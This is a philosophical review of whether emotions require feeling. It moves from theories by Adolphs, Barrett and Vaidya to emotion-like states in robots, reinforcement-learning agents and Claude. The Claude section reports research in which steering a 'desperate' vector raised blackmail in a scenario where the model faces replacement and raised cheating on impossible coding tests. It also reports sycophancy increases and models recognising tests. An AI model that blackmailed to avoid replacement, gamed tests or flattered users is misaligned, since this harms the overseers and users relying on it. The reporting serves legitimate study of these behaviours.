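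Adolphs sides with Fanselow, though he agrees that a drug that left people feeling just as anxious would have failed at one of its main purposes. That is true even if anxiety never causes anyone to do anything, because people want relief from it for its own sake.

The case also would not show that the man's anxiety has no effect on what he does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that his survival circuits contribute 6 points towards staying at home and his feeling contributes 3, and that he goes out if the total is below 7. A drug that cuts the circuits' contribution to 2 lowers the total from 9 to 5, so he goes to the party. The feeling still contributes its 3 points, and without it he might stay at the party longer. To test whether the feeling has an effect, researchers would need a drug that reduced his anxiety without changing his survival circuits.

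### Barrett's constructed emotions

Barrett doubts that scientists can tell from the outside which emotion an animal is in. On her theory, the brain uses similar past events to guess what is causing ambiguous signals from the body and the surroundings, and the guess prepares the body for action. If the brain draws on earlier escapes from danger, the result is an instance of fear. Children learn which events belong together partly from the words adults use. Barrett concludes that a racing heart has no emotional meaning of its own, and she compares emotions to money, which exists because people agree to treat bits of paper as valuable.

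Adolphs takes Barrett to hold that every emotion includes conscious *affect*, a basic experience of pleasure or displeasure and of being worked up or calm. In the 2019 dialogue, Barrett did say that every instance of emotion includes affect, but she called it a misperception that her theory is only about conscious experience. On her account, a man can be angry and feel tense and unpleasant without knowing that he is angry. In 2026 Adolphs described her theory as one about emotion concepts. That description is also too narrow, because what Barrett calls a concept includes a plan for action, and she had told him that an instance of anger is a functional state.

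Barrett's best objection is about a motionless animal. One scientist may infer that it is afraid and another that it is confused and alert, and she asked who would be right. Agreement between scientists would not settle it, since they could all be wrong. Adolphs replied that astronomers also infer stars from what their telescopes show, and asked whether she thought stars were not objective. The comparison shows that something we infer can still be objective, but it does not help us decide whether the animal is afraid or confused. His theory suggests a better answer, which is to look at many causes and effects together. A rat that freezes at a predator's smell, runs when a hiding place is near and stays jumpy afterwards is much harder to describe as merely confused.

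Conscious affect could be a necessary part of emotion without helping to cause action, because one part of a state can be present every time while another part causes all of the state's effects. According to Adolphs and colleagues, Barrett holds that the same representations that shape an animal's action also become its experience. She could say that the experience therefore shapes the action, but an epiphenomenalist could accept her account of the brain and still say that the experience has no effect on the action.

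### Anger as a judgement

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, goes further than Adolphs and argues that some emotions, such as anger, need neither a feeling nor any change in the body.

1. If a feeling or a bodily state were essential to anger, nobody could lose it and still be angry.
2. People can use meditation and breathing exercises to get rid of both the feeling and the bodily tension while they remain angry.
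3. So neither is essential to anger, and what remains is the judgement that someone has done them wrong.
4. A machine with general intelligence could make that judgement.
5. So a machine could be angry.

Step 4 relies on what Ned Block calls access consciousness. Information is conscious in this sense if an agent can use it in reasoning, speech and action, whether or not having it feels like anything. Vaidya argues that a machine with general intelligence would meet this condition. He does not extend the argument to every emotion, and thinks rage and compassion require feelings. He also admits that anyone who believes all emotions are essentially feelings can reject his conclusion.

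A more damaging objection does not require that belief. A woman may still judge, thirty years later, that her father treated her very badly, but no longer be angry with him. If that is possible, the judgement is not enough for anger, and the person who meditates until she feels nothing may have stopped being angry. Vaidya answers that the meditator still has a reason to act against the person who harmed her, but so does the daughter. A calm judgement also lacks most of the features on Adolphs and Andler's list, since it need not interrupt anything, vary in intensity or prepare the body. A machine that only judged would therefore probably not count as angry on their approach either.

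Vaidya has similar trouble with a man who is frightened on a bridge he judges to be safe. Vaidya says the man has the feeling of fear without the emotion, because he does not judge that he is in danger. Suppose the man then refuses to take another step. On Vaidya's account, the emotion cannot be what stops him, so the cause must be the feeling or the bodily state behind it.

Vaidya's own reason for learning to control anger suggests the same thing. He says the feeling and the tension often interfere when a person has to perform. A surgeon who is furious with a colleague may breathe slowly until her hands are steady, yet still judge him just as harshly. If she then operates better, the improvement comes from losing the feeling, the tension or both, but we cannot tell which from her case.

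## Artificial systems in which emotion-like states steer action, 2010 to 2026

Nobody can remove a person's feeling of anger while keeping everything else in her brain the same. Engineers can come closer to that experiment with a machine by adding, deleting or strengthening a single inner state and seeing whether the machine then acts differently. The result shows whether the state causes action, but it is much weaker evidence about feeling, since nobody knows how to check whether the machine feels anything.

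### Robots that must choose between food and rest

In 2010 Parisi and Petrosino reported experiments with simulated robots that had to satisfy two motivations at once. *The other half of the embodied mind* (Parisi, 2011) explains the idea behind them. An animal has to choose which motivation to pursue and then pursue it, and it can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might find water easily but look for it at the wrong times. Parisi proposed that an animal pursues whichever motivation is most intense at a given moment, and that emotions change these intensities so that the animal switches between motivations faster and more sensibly.

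The robots were simulated Kheperas, small round robots with two wheels. Each kind had to eat and do one other thing: drink, escape a predator, find a mate, look after offspring, or rest after an injury. A neural network controlled the wheels. Its input units carried information about the surroundings, such as the position of food or a predator, and about the robot's own body, such as hunger, thirst or damage. Connections of different strengths passed activation from these units to a layer of internal units, and then to output units that set the speed of each wheel.

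For each pair of motivations, Parisi and Petrosino compared a population that had only this network with one that also had an "emotional circuit" of one or two extra units. An emotional unit received activation from selected inputs, such as the pain sensor, and sent it either to the internal units or directly to the wheel units. Unlike the ordinary units, it responded only when its input passed a threshold, and its activation could last for several cycles after the input stopped. It also lacked the constant background input, or bias, that ordinary units have.

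The strengths of the connections evolved, as did the emotional unit's threshold and the persistence of its activation. Robots with higher fitness left more offspring, which inherited their parents' values with small random changes. In the experiment on injury, the robots lived in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with four patches of food. The simulation damaged a robot's body at random moments, with varying severity and for an unpredictable time, and the pain sensor registered the damage on a scale from 0 to 1. A damaged robot that kept moving fast lost fitness in proportion to the damage, but a robot that never moved could not eat.

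The following calculation is invented and far simpler than the evolved networks. The urge to eat equals hunger, the urge to rest equals pain, and the stronger urge determines the action. When pain exceeds 0.5, the emotional unit adds 0.4 to the urge to rest. Once pain falls below 0.5, that addition shrinks by 0.1 per cycle.

| Cycle | Hunger | Pain | Added by the unit | Urge to rest with the unit | Robot without the unit | Robot with the unit |
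|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Looks for food | Looks for food |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Looks for food | Rests |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Looks for food | Rests |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.65 | Looks for food | Looks for food |

The robot with the unit ignores a scratch, stops for an injury and stays still for a moment after the worst is over. In the real networks, no single unit represented the urge to eat or the urge to rest, and the urges competed across all the connections at once.

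In all five pairs, the robots with the emotional circuit reached higher fitness. When the predator appeared, they stopped looking for food and fled immediately, while the others switched more slowly and had shorter lives. Injured robots with the circuit moved only when their pain was very low. When pain and hunger were both severe, the robots whose circuit connected directly to the wheels stopped completely.

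The circuit changed what the robots did, but perhaps not because it was emotional. The comparison robots had fewer units and no way to carry activation over from one cycle to the next. A little memory would help any robot that keeps losing sight of a predator, even if the memory were not part of an emotion circuit. A fairer comparison would give the other robots the same number of extra units with the same memory, connected to inputs unrelated to danger or damage. The pain unit is also a very simple emotion state. It links one kind of event to one kind of response, which makes it more like a reflex with a threshold and a memory than like a phobic man's fear of dead birds.

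Parisi went further and described the emotions of such robots as really "felt", meaning that they play a definite functional role in the robot's behaviour. The experiment does show that the robots feel in this sense. But this definition only renames the causal role, and anyone who doubts that filling the role is enough for feeling has no reason to accept it. Parisi's own theory is another reason for doubt, because he follows James and Damasio in holding that felt emotion in animals comes largely from exchanges between the brain and organs such as the heart and gut, which his robots lacked.

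### Van Rysewyk on robot pain

In 2013, the philosopher Simon van Rysewyk used the pain robots as evidence for the identity theory. His argument has the same form as Lewis's deduction about fear.

1. What makes a state pain for a robot is that it fills the role of pain in that robot.
2. In these robots, activity in the emotional circuit fills that role.
3. Therefore pain, for these robots, is activity in the emotional circuit.

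He also reasoned that two pains could have the same sensory quality but hurt to different degrees if only one came with a strong wish to make it stop. He concluded that no sensation is painful until it arouses an aversion, so an engineer who wants to build pain into a robot has to connect the damage sensor to the robot's motivations, as the emotional circuit does.

The argument is weak because "role" is ambiguous. Van Rysewyk describes the functionalist's pain as a *sensory qualitative state* with certain causes and effects. If the role includes a felt quality, premise 2 requires evidence that activity in the circuit has one, and fitness scores and wheel speeds don't provide that evidence. If the role consists only of causes and effects, premise 2 is plausible, but the conclusion no longer establishes whether the robot feels anything. Van Rysewyk himself objects to behaviourism on the grounds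 that two subjects can respond identically to a stimulus and have different experiences. The same objection applies to two robots with identical circuits, unless the identity theory is true.

He contrasts this work with another line of research on robot emotion, which he calls a type of psychological behaviourism because it explains emotional behaviour by events in the environment rather than by inner states. His examples include Picard, two other roboticists and Adolphs's 2005 chapter, even though Adolphs had made the same charge against others in that chapter.

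Parisi's 2011 article, which van Rysewyk cites, may explain the mistake. It has a very similar list that also includes Adolphs, but its complaint is that robots display or recognise emotions without having any. Parisi may have cited Adolphs's chapter only as a discussion of such robots. Someone who took over the list and changed the complaint to behaviourism would have assigned Adolphs the view he argues against. Van Rysewyk counts Breazeal as a functionalist, while Parisi lists her among those whose robots only display emotion, although Kismet's fear state changed its choice of action. Writers on robotics have evidently come to use "behaviourist" loosely, for work that leaves out whatever they think matters most.

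### Signals that change learning and signals for show

It is easier to tell whether an emotion signal has an effect inside a machine than whether the machine's designer is a behaviourist. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) reviewed 52 papers from about twenty years of work on emotion in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The review distinguishes emotion signals that affect the agent's own learning or choices from those that inform the people around it.

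In the simplest case, where nothing follows the action, the agent revises its estimate of how good the action is by the rule

> new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

An imaginary delivery robot expects a reward of 10 from a short cut and gets 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, its new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 9.4. Its designer also copies the shortfall into a signal called "disappointment", which turns down the mouth on the robot's screen. Deleting this signal would change the face but leave the estimate at 9.4. If disappointment also raised the learning rate to 0.5, the new estimate would be 7, and the robot would give up the short cut after fewer failures. Deleting the signal would then change where the robot goes.

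In the first robot, the shortfall produces both the disappointment signal and the revised estimate, but the signal does not affect the revision. In learning, then, disappointment is like felt qualities in Jackson's epiphenomenalism. The signal may still be useful if it gives the robot a sad face that prompts someone to move an obstacle. In the second robot, disappointment changes what the robot learns from a bad result, which makes it more like guilt in the feedback theory of Baumeister and his colleagues.

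Moerland and his colleagues warn that the name "reinforcement learning" may remind psychologists of conditioning experiments. The two are related, but researchers can read and alter these programs' estimates of value, as they could with Kismet's scores. The 52 papers nevertheless give no reason to think that any signal was felt, since a designer can attach the word "joy" to almost any number in the program.

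### Emotion vectors in Claude

Nobody attached emotion words to the inner states of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models first to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, and then to answer as a helpful assistant. Representing emotions helps a model predict what an angry customer or a desperate character will do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and asked whether they affect its behaviour.

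The researchers began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The stories could not use the word or a direct synonym. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral dialogues. They called the result an "emotion vector", which is a direction in the space of possible activations.

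The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says his pain has gone after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version of the message and 8,000 in another. Although only one digit differs, the "terrified" vector was considerably more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model's reply.

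To test whether the vectors cause anything, the researchers *steered* the model. If **a** is the model's activations at some point, N their usual size and **v** an emotion vector of length 1, steering replaces **a** with

> **a** + sN**v**,

where s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a push one-twentieth the size of the usual activations, and a negative strength pushes the other way.

One experiment measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. The researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been level with another would then win about 77 per cent of comparisons in the first case and 15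 per cent in the second. These effects are large, but the steering strength of 0.5 was very high. Steering on the words that describe an activity might also change what the model takes the activity to be, for example by making an innocent invitation seem like a trap.

The other experiments measured actions. In one scenario, the model played a company email assistant that discovered it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In seven other tasks, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass, and the researchers counted how often it cheated.

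| Behaviour | Steering | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 22% |
| Blackmail | Towards "desperate" (0.05) | 72% |
| Blackmail | Away from "calm" (0.05) | 66% |
| Blackmail | Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" (0.05) | 0% |
| Cheating on code | Away from "desperate" (0.1) | About 5% |
| Cheating on code | Towards "desperate" (0.1) | About 70% |
| Cheating on code | Away from "calm" (0.1) | About 65% |
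| Cheating on code | Towards "calm" (0.1) | About 10% |

Disruption might explain part of the drop in blackmail, because blackmail takes planning and any steering could upset a plan. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced it. At high strength, steering towards "angry" made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. But disruption does not easily explain why steering towards "desperate" more than tripled the rate while steering away from it brought the rate to zero.

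The cheating results are unusually clear evidence that an emotion-like state can steer behaviour without being expressed. When the researchers pushed the model towards "desperate", it cheated more, but its written reasoning could remain orderly and show no sign of desperation. A psychologist reading only that text would have missed the state changing the behaviour. When the researchers pushed the model away from "calm", it wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. A tutoring program that smiles without any inner state behind the smile is the reverse of the "desperate" case.

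The vectors also affected less dramatic behaviour. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more inclined to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher. With more of the "loving" vector, the model encouraged a user who believed his paintings foretold disasters.

Other researchers have found similar structures. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Zou and colleagues used emotion directions to change how often models refused requests, and Wang and colleagues altered emotional expression by changing specific components of the network. Evidence for these structures therefore comes from more than one group, but the experiments on blackmail and cheating come only from a company studying its own product, so independent replication of them would be valuable.

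### A concept of desperation or a state of desperation

The "desperate" vector looks more like an emotion state than Parisi and Petrosino's pain unit does. Many kinds of situation activate it, including a user's eviction notice, repeated failures in a coding task and the threat of replacement, and it makes more than one kind of response more likely. But its activation did not last as human emotions usually do. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next stretch of text, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The researchers looked for a lasting record of a speaker's mood but found no convincing evidence of one. They point out that the model can look back at earlier text, so it could reconstruct a mood at each step instead of maintaining one.

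Adolphs compared a language model's knowledge of fear to that of S.M., the patient without an amygdala. The steering experiments weaken this comparison because the model's concept of desperation changes how its assistant character acts, while S.M.'s concept of fear apparently did not keep her away from snakes. The researchers call this a "functional emotion", which they say does not imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotion.

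*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that an agent can represent an emotion concept without having that emotion. A model uses emotion concepts to predict text, so steering with them should change its output even if it has no emotions of its own. Better evidence of emotion would be a state that follows the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts in the training text do not fully explain.

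In the Anthropic study, the "desperate" vector became active during a long coding session when the model's reasoning included the fact that it had used 501,000 tokens, or pieces of text, of a limited budget. This fact concerns the system's own operation, but the model could have learned to give its character this desperation from human writing, which often describes people running out of time and money. A stronger test would need a difficulty that only a language model has and that resembles nothing in human stories.

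### Can a model detect its own states?

Adolphs's monitoring function requires an agent to detect its own state and act on it. A chatbot that says it is anxious may only be continuing the conversation plausibly. To address this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and then asked the model about its internal state. If the model correctly reports the concept, there is some reason to think that the added representation caused the report.

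According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, detected the additions in about 20 per cent of trials, and less capable models did much worse. VentureBeat reports that the models often made up further details about their experiences, and that Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate rates of detecting added concepts and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Without false alarms, even an unreliable ability can be informative. If an experiment added a concept in half of the trials, a model that detected only 20 per cent of the additions would still be right whenever it reported one. But when it reported nothing, the chance that a concept had been added would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about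 44 per cent, so the lack of a report would be only weak evidence that nothing was added.

Lindsey told Transformer that the ability emerged without training, while Macar and colleagues found that it comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both can be true, because that training may bring out an ability nobody set out to teach.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open-source models and found that the models could often detect an anomaly but could not reliably identify its content. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". This resembles alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and would limit regulation in the same way, because the right response depends on the emotion. Slow breathing, for example, helps with panic but does not repair the harm behind guilt.

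These experiments therefore support only the first part of the monitoring function, and only some of the time. The injected concepts were not chosen as emotions that needed regulating, and reporting a state is different from correcting it. When the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat in an orderly tone, its reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed the state, though nobody had asked. Sofroniew and colleagues propose that developers could monitor the vectors while a model is in use and intervene when desperation is high. The monitoring would then happen outside the agent, much as people calmed Kismet by backing away.

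A direct test would induce the "desperate" state in a model during an impossible coding task and measure how often the model detects the state, names it and returns to honest work. Researchers would then disable the mechanism that detects the state. If cheating increased as a result, the model's monitoring would have been regulating its behaviour. That result would fully meet the functional part of Adolphs's description, but would leave open whether the monitoring involved a feeling.

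### Counterexample or copy

These systems can be read as refuting the claim that an account of emotion without feeling must be behaviourist. Parisi and Petrosino explained their robots' behaviour by a circuit, and Sofroniew and his colleagues explained Claude's cheating by a representation that its words did not reveal. Both explanations appeal to inner causes and leave feeling out, which is enough for the refutation even if the systems do feel something. Someone could object, however, that neither the pain unit nor the "desperate" vector is an emotion, and so neither is an example of emotion without feeling.

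The refutation needs only an explanation that appeals to inner causes and not to feeling, and both explanations meet that requirement. It does not have to show that these systems feel nothing. Its weakness is that someone may deny that the pain unit or the "desperate" vector is an emotion, in which case neither is an example of emotion without feeling.

On the other reading, these systems reproduce an organisation that feeling produces in animals. The people whose writing trained Claude had felt desperate, and their feelings may have helped to cause the rash acts they described. Claude could then have learned the pattern without the feeling. A player piano repeats a pianist's performance with no hands on the keys, but that does not show that her hands did nothing when she made the roll. "Imitation" may be the wrong word for this. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Boisseau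 argued in 2024 that language models do not strictly imitate, because an imitator must have some behaviour of its own to depart from.

The two readings are compatible, because the first concerns what counts as behaviourism and the second concerns what feelings do in people and animals. But the second also makes a claim about where the organisation came from, which researchers could test on agents that have never learned from human writing. Parisi and Petrosino's robots are a small step towards such a test, since evolution set the pain unit's threshold without any examples from creatures that feel. However, the designers had already decided to give damage its own unit.
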